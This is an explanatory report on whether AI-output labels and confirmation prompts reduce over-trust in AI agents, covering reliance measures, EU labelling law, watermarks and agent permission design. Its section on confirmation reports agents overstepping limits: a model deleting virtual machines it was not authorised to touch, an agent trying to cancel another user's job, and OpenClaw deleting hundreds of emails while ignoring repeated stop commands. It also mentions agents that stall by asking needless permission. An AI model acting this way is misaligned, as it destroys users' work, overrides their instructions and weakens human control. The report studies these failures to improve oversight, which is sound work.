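# AI labels and confirmation steps: do they reduce over-trust in what AI agents produce?

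## What it means to receive, trust and accept an agent's output

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages, buying things, deleting files or running code, as well as producing text. Agents make mistakes, and users accept some of them. Two common remedies are source labels and confirmation steps. A source label is a visible notice that an AI produced, or helped to produce, what the user is looking at. A confirmation step makes the agent stop until the user approves or refuses. Either remedy works only if it leads users to accept fewer wrong outputs while still accepting the right ones. To judge whether it does, we need to know what counts as accepting an output and when that happens.

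Suppose an office manager asks an agent to tell a customer the price of next year's contract. The list price is €14,200, but the agent swaps two digits and writes €12,400 in a polite, otherwise faultless email. It shows the manager the draft and offers to send it.

The manager receives the output when the draft appears on the screen. A source label could appear then as a line above the draft, and it could also go out with the email so that the customer sees it. A confirmation step would come next, when the agent stops before sending the email and waits for the manager to approve or reject it. The manager accepts the output by approving the email, which then goes out with the wrong price. The point of action is the moment when the manager can still decide whether the email takes effect.

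Acceptance does not always come after receipt or involve a confirmation step. The manager might copy €12,400 into a budget sheet and never send the email, which accepts the figure without triggering a confirmation step. If the manager had already told the agent to send routine emails without asking, acceptance came before the draft existed. The customer accepts the figure by believing it. A label can reach the customer directly, but a confirmation step protects the customer only through the manager.

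Acceptance is hard to observe from outside. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people scrutinise chatbot answers in real conversations, notes that chat records show what users say next but largely omit their private beliefs and later decisions. The records therefore show that a user received an answer, but seldom whether they accepted it. Confirmation steps are easier to study in this respect because the user's approval is recorded.

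### Trust, reliance and acceptance

The vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as switching the automation on or leaving it to run. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the person acts on that intention as far as circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a tired manager who has little trust in an agent may still press "send".

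Acceptance is narrower than reliance. The manager relies on the agent for customer email in general, over weeks, while acceptance is a decision about one output, in this case the email with €12,400 in it.

People can trust and rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", and they traced monitoring failures and biased decisions to misuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers altogether, which undermined the benefits of having them. A remedy for misuse that made people reject useful automation would replace one failure with another. *The Decision to Verify*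 (2026), on people who search for information with conversational agents, warns that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance, though researchers have studied it less.

Over-trust is trust beyond what a system's reliability warrants. Experimenters can't observe it directly, but they can count how often people accept wrong or unwanted output as a result. An agent's output can be correct but still unwanted. For example, if a manager asked an agent only to draft an email, the manager should refuse to let the agent send it, even if the price in it is correct.

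### Automation bias

One common explanation for over-trust is automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's answer as a substitute for looking and thinking. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests it as one reason why physicians adopt wrong AI recommendations. The bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The manager could make both errors at once by sending €12,400 because the agent proposed it and not opening the price list because nothing on the screen suggested doing so.

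An experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece shows that the bias can depend on the direction of the error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave each teacher a student exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out that the proper mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an AI grading system had. When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the proper one under the AI label than under the colleague label. The label made no detectable difference when the 5 was too generous.

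So these teachers did not defer to the AI in every case. The 22% is also relative to an already sizeable error. In the harsh version, teachers who believed a colleague had done the marking still finished about 1.4 points from the proper mark, and the AI label added roughly 0.3 points to that. Because every mark in the experiment was wrong, the result does not show whether the same teachers would have left a correct AI mark alone.

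### Counting right and wrong acceptances

A test of labels or confirmation steps needs both correct and incorrect outputs, because people can rely on AI too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Subtracting the percentage of incorrect outputs that people accept from the percentage of correct outputs they accept gives discrimination, in percentage points. A user who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero, while one who accepts every correct output and rejects every incorrect one scores 100.

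As an invented example, suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong. At first, people accept 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The designers try a notice, which lowers both rates by 10 percentage points. Separately, they try a step that lowers only the acceptance rate for wrong outputs, to 40%.

| Invented example | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | All approvals (of 100) | Discrimination |
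|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 76 (95%) | 14 (70%) | 90 | 25 points |
| With the notice | 68 (85%) | 12 (60%) | 80 | 25 points |
| With the step | 76 (95%) | 8 (40%) | 84 | 55 points |

With the notice, users accept 2 fewer wrong outputs and 8 fewer right ones. They have become warier of everything. A user who ignored the notice and threw away one approved output in nine at random would end up with nearly the same counts. The notice can still be worthwhile where a mistake would do serious harm, because refusing four sound bank transfers may do less damage than letting one bad one through. It probably isn't worthwhile for routine email. With the confirmation step, users accept 6 fewer wrong outputs and no fewer right ones, which is an improvement whatever the stakes.

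The first pattern also appears in real studies. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how far people followed the advice did not detectably differ between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper cautions against reading the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart. Unlike the invented notice, which reduces acceptance, the explanations increased it.

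*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) presents the same idea more formally, treating oversight as a signal-detection task, in which a person tries to pick out a signal from noise. This framework separates the person's sensitivity, which is how well they tell right from wrong, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they say yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual scores for accuracy and agreement can hide a shift in that criterion.

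The standard measure of sensitivity (d′) converts each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations, and subtracts the position for wrong outputs from the position for right ones. In the invented example, d′ starts at 1.12, and the confirmation step raises it to 1.90. The notice lowers it to 0.78, even though the plain difference stays at 25 points, because a drop from 95% to 85% is larger on a bell curve than a drop from 70% to 60%. The plain difference is easier to read and doesn't assume a bell curve, but an unchanged difference is weak evidence that nothing has changed, especially when one of the rates is close to 100%.

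*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When a person's first judgement differed from the AI's, people adopted 34% of the right advice and about 20% of the wrong advice. Discrimination, the difference between those two rates, was therefore about 14 points. If anything, people changed their minds too rarely, since the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

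That figure may not apply to agents. Berger and colleagues studied people who had already formed a view before hearing a second opinion, whereas the manager reading a finished draft usually has no view of the price for the draft to contradict. The teachers, too, were judging a mark someone else had supplied, and no agent was waiting to act on their answer.

A user who accepts a right output may have judged it well or may already have held the same opinion. The two acceptance rates cannot distinguish these cases, which is a reason to ask people to decide first, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that measures based on outcomes alone cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. Both objections apply most strongly to claims about how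 an individual user reasons. They matter less when an experimenter randomly assigns people to see a label or not, because prior agreement should then be about equally common in both groups.

### Stated trust and approval rates

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than planting errors in its output and counting how many they miss, and many studies do only that. But people can report less trust in a system even as their over-trust grows. Schlicker and colleagues had 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Over the session, the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% in the first block of recordings to 0% in the last. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, so over-trust almost certainly grew, because the AI had become far less reliable.

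Their decisions support this. In the last block, where the AI was wrong every time, participants classified 58% of the recordings correctly and, since there were only two possible answers, gave the AI's wrong answer for the other 42%. That figure overstates the AI's influence, because participants would have made some of those errors without it and the researchers had also mismatched sound and picture in that block. But participants who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's answer did no worse on those first judgements as the session went on. Only one in eight participants reported, without being asked, that the system had become less reliable.

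Warnings can also lower people's stated trust without changing their behaviour much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that explicit warnings lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot but had limited effect on their susceptibility to its advice. People who trust AI more are not always more likely to defer to it. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that general trust in AI did not predict who reversed a judgement after reading an AI's counterarguments. Low confidence in one's own judgement and a sense that the question was hard mattered more. Lee and See report an older, more surprising result: when an automated system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others.

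Approval rates at least record behaviour, but they mix the two kinds of acceptance together. A perfect reviewer of the 100 invented outputs would approve the 80 that are right. Users who see the notice also approve 80, but 12 of those are wrong. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, note that researchers agree on no single correct acceptance rate, and list three ways of calling a rate excessive. The first is that people accept more often than the system is right. The notice passes this test, with 80 approvals for 80 right outputs, while the much better step fails with 84. The second is that people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. Even the starting position would pass this test, although 14 of the 20 errors get through. The third compares how often people abandon a correct judgement of their own for a wrong suggestion with how often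 they abandon a wrong judgement for a correct suggestion, which requires knowing what they would have decided alone.

The approval rate also depends on the agent. If the same users, who approve 95% of correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones, move to an agent that is right 98% of the time, they will approve between 94 and 95 of every 100 outputs instead of 90. A very high approval rate in a company's usage data could therefore come from attentive people with a good agent or from people who click "yes" to everything. Telling the two apart requires knowing which approved outputs were wrong. Experimenters know this because they planted the errors, but a usage log normally records the click and not whether the output was correct.

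## The case for labelling AI output

The customer who receives the €12,400 email probably can't tell that an agent wrote it. Supporters of source labels would argue that the customer has a right to know, and would read the price more carefully if they knew. The customer might compare it with last year's contract, notice the drop and ask about it before putting it in a budget.

This argument joins a claim about rights to a claim about protection, and the two need different evidence.

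### A right to know and a means of protection

Both claims assume that people often can't recognise AI output unaided. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), a design study on labels for social media, cites a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues in which people detected deepfakes (AI-made media that falsely appear authentic) no better than chance, although some kinds of training and assistance helped. That evidence concerns people looking at content, much as the customer does, not people supervising agents. The manager asked the agent for the draft and already knows where it came from, so a label on it can only be a reminder. The manager could learn something new from a label on a document that both colleagues and agents have edited, or when the agent passes on another AI's work.

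Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read, in a statement reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026). This rights claim does not depend on labels changing behaviour. Someone who receives a letter of condolence may care whether a person wrote it, even if they would do nothing differently. A customer negotiating a contract may want to know whether they are dealing with anyone who has the authority to lower the price. An experiment showing that labels leave acceptance unchanged would not undermine this right, but the right also gives no reason to expect that labels will reduce wrong acceptances.

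The claim that labels protect people does depend on how people behave. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that telling people they are dealing with an AI is meant to help them make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. The reasoning is that people who know will check the output, and that checking will lead them to reject more errors. But readers may notice a label and still not check, or they may want to check but lack the means, like the customer without the price list.

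An AI label doesn't show people which outputs are wrong, because it looks the same on an email with the right price as on one with the wrong price. If it only makes people warier, they will reject right outputs along with wrong ones, as they did with the notice in the earlier invented example. People get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones only if the label leads them to check something that distinguishes the two, such as the price list.

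European policy relies on both claims. The Commission's guidelines mention overreliance. But in the EU's voluntary labelling code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, independent experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) state that labels on deepfakes and published text are meant to tell people about the AI's role, not whether the content is trustworthy. The two claims also require different labels. Seeing one accurate notice once is enough to satisfy a right to know, but to be protected, people need to see a notice when they are about to act and can still check the content.

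### How labels are produced, and where they fail

The simplest method is self-declaration. TikTok and YouTube, for example, require uploaders to disclose realistic AI-made content. Dishonest uploaders can ignore the rule, and even people who want to follow it disagree about what counts. One creator LeeYouk interviewed did not disclose using an AI tool to adapt magazine images to a page layout. The creator considered these minor adjustments and worried that a label would make viewers assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

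Signed metadata relies less on people to disclose AI use honestly when they post. Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its visible content. Under C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from, the tool that makes an image can attach a record stating that AI produced it and when. The tool also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then use software to check the signature and recalculate the hash. The check fails if someone has altered the image or the record. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the EU code's criteria for signed metadata.

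The record is easy to lose, though. A screenshot doesn't copy the metadata, and platforms often strip it from uploads. LeeYouk cites an audit in which Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded content carrying standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only 61% of the uploads received a label. Plain text in a chat or on a web page has nowhere to store metadata. A valid signature shows who signed the record but doesn't show whether the content is true.

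A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In an image, it consists of pixel changes too small to see. For text, one common method works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. At each step, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into two halves, and the system makes the model more likely to choose from one of them, the favoured half. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens in a text.

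Watermarks are harder to detect reliably in short texts. Suppose 60% of the tokens in a watermarked text are favoured, compared with 50% by chance. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the detector counts about 600 favoured tokens instead of 500, which is more than six standard deviations above chance. Almost no human-written text would score that high. In a text of 50 tokens, it counts about 30 instead of 25, and roughly one human-written text in ten would score at least as high. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore exempt text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The email with €12,400 in it would probably be too short to watermark. Rewording or translating a longer text can also destroy the watermark by replacing the favoured tokens.

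Watermark detectors generally recognise only the marks they were built for, so a reader who doesn't know which system produced a text may need to try several detectors. Companies have begun to cooperate on this. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes partnerships with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others to promote trust across platforms, alongside Google's own watermark, SynthID.

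Forensic detection looks for statistical traces that AI systems leave in their output, so it is the only technical option when nobody marked the content or someone removed the mark. It is also the least dependable option. Bontcheva and colleagues judged in June 2026 that such detectors were not mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements, and left detection optional. For most images, audio and video, they ask companies to combine signed metadata with a watermark, because no single technique is good enough. For free-form text, they ask only for a watermark.

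With gaps in every method, people can't safely treat an unlabelled item as human work.

### Labels in products

In a chat window, the label is usually a banner, a badge or an opening message from the chatbot saying it is an AI. The European Commission accepts any of these, but rejects vaguer notices such as calling the system an "assistant", a line in the terms and conditions, or a general statement that "services on this website use AI". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission wants to avoid habituation, where people gradually stop noticing a message they see repeatedly. Web designers call this "banner blindness".

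Many chatbots also display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near the text box. Unlike a source label, this line concerns reliability. It shares the source label's main weakness, because it appears under both correct and incorrect answers and leaves users to work out which ones to check.

On social media, the label is a tag on the post. Meta's "AI info" tag shows whether the label is based on a technical signal or the uploader's disclosure, and LinkedIn displays any provenance details still in the file. The EU code offers free icons that combine the letters "AI" with the word "generated" or "modified". Bontcheva and colleagues report that in user tests across several member states, icons with such a word did significantly better on noticeability and clarity than those without one. The tests measured whether people understood the icon, but understanding it may not change what they accept.

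How to label agents' work is less settled. Some coding agents name themselves as co-author in the record of each change. A programmer who reviews the change can see this, but people who use the finished software normally can't. The European Commission suggests putting an AI label at the top of any email that an agent generates and sends to a person.

### The law in December 2026

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places these duties on developers and on organisations that use AI professionally:

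- Developers must design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.
- Developers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text, and must give people a way to detect the marks.
- Organisations must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.
- Organisations must tell people when they are using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them.

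Generative systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. That transition has ended, so all four duties are in force. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. People who use AI only for personal purposes do not have to label what they make.

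The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both judged it adequate. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one of its two parts, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the part on marking and detection. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

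People can't see machine-readable marks, so these are not source labels in the sense used here. To find one, someone has to suspect that AI made the content and then run a detector. The European Commission defines a person's "first exposure" to this information as the moment when they decide to verify the content and open the detection tool. The protection claim depends on people scrutinising content more once they know AI made it, but these marks inform only people who have already decided to check. For free-form text, Bontcheva and colleagues let companies restrict unreliable watermark detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, so an ordinary reader who suspects that AI wrote a message may have no way to check.

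China puts more weight on labels that people can see. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require a visible label on AI-generated content, including text, that could confuse or mislead the public. They also require a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tag posts accordingly. A user may ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the user must then label it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

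California's AI Transparency Act covers less. As LeeYouk summarises it, large providers must embed hidden disclosures in AI-generated audiovisual content and offer users the option of a visible one, but the Act doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and set a January 2027 start for a separate duty on large platforms to show people provenance data. Another California law, in force since July 2019, is more relevant to agents that sell things. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

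### When human review removes the label

Article 50 exempts organisations from labelling an AI-written article on a matter of public interest if the article has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The exception for reviewed articles makes sense if labels are meant to protect readers, because someone with relevant knowledge has already checked the text for them. It is harder to justify if readers have a right to know that an AI wrote the article, since review doesn't change that. The protection also depends on how well the reviewer spots errors. If the reviewer misses one, readers will see it in an unlabelled article that an organisation has put its name to.

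The European Commission tries to prevent this by requiring reviewers to deliberately examine the substance, have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts. Grammar corrections, cursory approval and review by another AI system don't count. The exception lapses if an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

Enforcing that standard will be difficult because the code does not require anyone to document the review of individual texts (Bontcheva and colleagues). Signatories outside the media must have a review policy, assign staff to it and identify who is responsible, while media companies can rely on existing editorial procedures. An inspector could confirm that a company has a sound policy and a named editor and still find no record of whether anyone checked a particular article.

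A similar exception affects the manager's email. According to the European Commission, a company needn't tell customers that a reply was AI-generated if its staff have "properly reviewed and sent" it. If the agent writes to the customer by itself, the customer must be told that it is an AI. The Commission warns companies not to avoid disclosure merely because human review was possible. It is less clear whether the exception covers a reply that the agent sends after the manager glances at the draft and presses "approve". If it does, adding a confirmation step would remove the customer's label, and the customer's protection would depend entirely on how carefully the manager had read the draft.

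### Content and actions

Most labelling rules cover what an agent writes or shows rather than what it does. The table shows how the European Commission's reading of Article 50 applies to several things an agent might produce, and includes the code's exemption for very short text.

| What the agent produces | Visible notice required? | Machine-readable mark required? |
|---|---|---|
| An email that it sends to a customer itself | Yes, naming the person it acts for | Yes, unless very short |
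| An email that a person properly reviews and sends | No | Yes, unless very short |
| A public-interest article, published without review | Yes | Yes |
| The same article after substantive review, with someone editorially responsible | No | Yes |
| Source code | No | No |
| A click or web request | No | No |

The last two rows cover much of what agents do. The Commission excludes them from the marking rules on the grounds that marks exist to help people recognise content, and people don't normally read web requests. But a web request can place an order or delete a customer's records, so an agent can do a lot of damage without producing anything the rules cover.

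Article 50's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI applies closer to the moment when an agent acts. The European Commission thinks agents should identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, including when they ask for authorisation. It also thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. This would put a source label inside a confirmation step. However, the notice would only confirm that an AI was asking. It wouldn't reveal that the price was wrong, or that the manager had asked only for a draft and didn't want the agent to send it. Article 50 also doesn't require the agent to wait for an answer.

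Even this notice may be unnecessary in many workplaces. The Commission's examples of obvious AI include internal assistants for trained staff and code-review chatbots available only to professional developers. That is reasonable if the purpose is to tell people something they don't know. But it also means that the rules do least for people who work with AI every day, who can over-trust it even though they know what it is.

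### Saying what the AI did

Some designers want labels to describe what the AI did, not just disclose that it was used. The EU code encourages a second layer behind the icon, where a reader could learn, for example, that AI had altered a face in a photograph. Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage developers to record the type of edit in the file's metadata. Both measures are optional, and a task force is to work out how the second layer would operate.

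*Unspectacular Feed* goes further by letting creators who post an image state which AI techniques they used and why, attach the source images and prompts, and mark the regions that AI changed. Viewers can blur those regions and read the creator's explanation in their place. They can also look up the creator's past disclosures and check the creator's account against the result of an automatic detector.

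An agent's email might carry a comparable label showing that the agent typed the price itself rather than copying it from the price list. Unlike "AI-generated", this label would vary between emails, and it would show the manager which figure most needs checking.

More detailed labels require people to disclose more about how they used AI, which they may be reluctant to do. One creator in LeeYouk's preliminary interviews regarded prompts as proprietary creative work, and a viewer feared that others would misuse them. An agent could avoid this reluctance by logging its own steps automatically, but the log would have to be accurate and short enough to read.

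LeeYouk tested the design with 15 creators, who uploaded posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers, who each assessed nine such posts. Creators said that the disclosures helped them explain their production choices precisely. Viewers consulted the disclosures and the creators' records, became more aware of partial AI edits, and questioned the detector's reliability. When they approved of a creator's disclosure, they did not consistently trust what the image showed. This caution is appropriate because a creator can fully and honestly describe how they edited a picture and still be wrong about the event in it.

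## The case for asking users to confirm, and the case for asking less

A label doesn't stop an email from being sent, so if the manager overlooks the line above the draft, the email with €12,400 in it still goes out. A confirmation step gives the manager a chance to correct the price before the customer sees it. The people who build and study agents disagree about how often to ask for confirmation. The evidence on both sides concerns people who supervise agents, most of whom are programmers, and much of it comes from companies that sell the agents.

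### Why ask at all

Users know things that an agent can't work out by reasoning. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that a request often leaves out what makes an action right or wrong, so even a perfect model couldn't recover it. "Fix this bug," for example, doesn't specify whether the agent may change a shared database to do so. The paper cites work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which asking for clarification improved agents' task success by up to 74%. That result supports asking questions more directly than asking for approval, because a request for approval brings out the missing information only if the user notices that the agent has guessed wrong.

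A wrong guess can lead to overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes a case in which a user had authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbered 1 to 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked. Without asking, it picked machines 5, 6 and 7, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. A prompt reading "Clean up machine 5?" would have given the user a good chance of catching the mistake, because they had just named three other machines.

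Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from 25 March 2026, describes a similar case, adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

Confirmation matters most when an action can't be undone. In a conversation, a mistake usually stays on the screen as text. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or transfer money unintentionally. A manager can correct a budget sheet next week but can't take back an email that a customer has read, so confirmation is only useful before the email is sent.

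Refusing, by contrast, usually does little harm. If the manager turns down a correct email by mistake, the agent can propose it again a minute later. If the manager approves the wrong one, the company must either give up €1,800 or argue with a customer who has its offer in writing. That difference justifies refusing when in doubt, but it doesn't settle how many prompts a person should have to answer, because even minor interruptions become a burden when there are hundreds of them.

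### From a proposed action to a real one

A language model produces text, so it acts by writing a call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to use with it. Separate software around the model then runs the call. A confirmation step sits between the two, and for the manager's email it works like this:

1. The model proposes a call to the email tool, with the customer's address and the full text of the message. Nothing has happened yet.
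2. The surrounding software intercepts the call and checks it against its rules. It might let the agent open the price list straight away but hold anything that sends a message.
3. The software shows the manager a description of the held call and waits.
4. If the manager approves, the software runs that call. If the manager refuses, the software drops it and tells the model, which can propose something else.

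Approval has to release the exact call that the manager saw. If the agent rewrites the email afterwards, the new version is a new call and needs its own approval. Chen and colleagues describe a related timing problem, in which an agent that works by clicking on a screen can look at a window, wait briefly and click after the window has changed. A pause for human approval lengthens that wait, so the software needs to check that the screen hasn't changed before it releases the click.

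The rules also need to depend on an action's consequences rather than on the kind of tool. Chen and colleagues note that a click can carry high risk if it confirms something destructive. A single typed command may bundle many steps and reach far more files than any click. They distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system uses to carry it out. A confirmation step controls the permission, so the software holds the call until the user confirms, even if the model fails to wait.

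### An instruction to wait is not a confirmation step

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduced her account, along with a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It kept issuing deletion commands. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer where it was working. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

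Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier part. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and her instruction was lost in the process. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue called her overconfidence a "rookie mistake".

During those weeks, the agent made suggestions and waited, so the instruction would have looked like a confirmation step. But the agent waited only because the text in front of the model told it to, and no software blocked the delete command until she approved it. Her messages telling it to stop also reached the model only as text and did not switch anything off.

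Compaction may not fully explain the deletion. Yue said she had earlier removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she wondered whether she had missed one. Either way, the deletion depended on how the model handled its instructions. In its apology, the agent reported that it had written a firm rule into its memory to show a plan, get explicit approval and only then act. That rule may last longer than a chat message, but it still depends on the model following it.

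Many products rely on rules of this sort. Wang and colleagues note that coding agents commonly read a file of plain-language instructions, which the model interprets and applies to itself. They call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". That overstates the problem, since models follow most instructions most of the time, but there is no other safeguard when a model fails to follow one.

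### What agents ask about

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve individual actions as the agent worked, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, such as particular folders, and 14 let them write rules. Many combined these methods. Wang and colleagues take the agreement between independent companies as a sign that people provide a more reliable check than any automated alternative. The agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest, because companies might adopt approval prompts without knowing whether they work. Prompts are easy to build and make the user share the blame when something goes wrong.

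Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for confirmation most often in its Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but it can read files in the user's working folders without asking. Anthropic recommends this mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Claude Code still asks in some cases in the more permissive modes, for example when a user or an organisation has set a tool to require confirmation.

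OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval based on where an action takes place. It can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands inside a sandbox, an area whose limits the computer enforces. By default, it must ask before going outside those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* and the related documentation cover the requests that would otherwise wait for a person, including network access that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to a new website.

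When OpenAI's models operate a computer through its screen, the model has to recognise for itself when to stop. OpenAI trains it to follow a confirmation policy, which the company places in the system message, a set of instructions that comes with the product. Outside developers can supply their own policy. This has more in common with Yue's instruction than with the boundary around Codex, although OpenAI trains for it and tests the result. The system card gives each model a score for three kinds of situation, where 1.00 is the best possible:

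| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | In general |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

If the scores are shares of test cases, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to follow the policy in about 2 of every 100 financial cases and 7 of every 100 general ones. The general score has barely changed since GPT-5.2, even though the models have become far more capable. Software that holds every payment wouldn't depend on the model to recognise one, but it would need a way to tell a payment from any other click. That is harder on an arbitrary web page than in a tool built for payments.

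The table also doesn't show how often the models ask for confirmation unnecessarily, which OpenAI counts as a fault too. In a separate test, a monitor checks for agents that avoid work by asking for permission when the task is already clear and no policy requires them to stop.

OpenAI has since given users more say in advance. In September 2026, it described its "dots", always-on agents that work across the apps a user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own. The document also covers custom rules and a separate check before the agent acts.

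### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, as well as safety functions in some regulated products. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

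None of this creates a general duty to ask before each action. The measures have to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a stop button and a well-informed supervisor might be enough. Article 14 comes closest to requiring a confirmation step in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

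Article 26 in turn requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) finds those conditions missing in much of today's practice. It argues that to oversee a system effectively, people must understand it, see enough of what it does, have real control over it and intervene in time. Companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources for the job, so users risk becoming "liability sponges", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. On this view, adding a confirmation prompt changes who is responsible and may not make anyone safer.

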